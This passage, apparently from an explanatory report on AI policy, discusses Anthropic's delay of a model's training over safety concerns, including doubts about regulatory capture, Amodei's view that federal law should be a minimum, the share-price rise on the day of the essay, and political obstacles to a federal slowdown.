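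The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate about AI is public. The charge also fits some of the rules better than others. Compulsory audits cost a small lab relatively more than a large one, but a ban on using a much stronger model for research mainly restrains whichever lab has the strongest model, which in November was often Anthropic. Amodei now says federal law should be a minimum that states may exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic's strategy, strongly agrees with both points.

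Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so the price shows no sign that the restraint was costly. But the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day as the index company MSCI was adding the stock.

Trump objects to the purpose of a slowdown because he thinks the country that wins AI wins everything. Unless he changes his mind, a federal law requiring one needs enough votes in Congress to override his veto. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and sees growing pressure for new restrictions. Until Congress acts, the only binding American rules are the states', and the pace of the leading labs depends on promises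 that each lab can withdraw.
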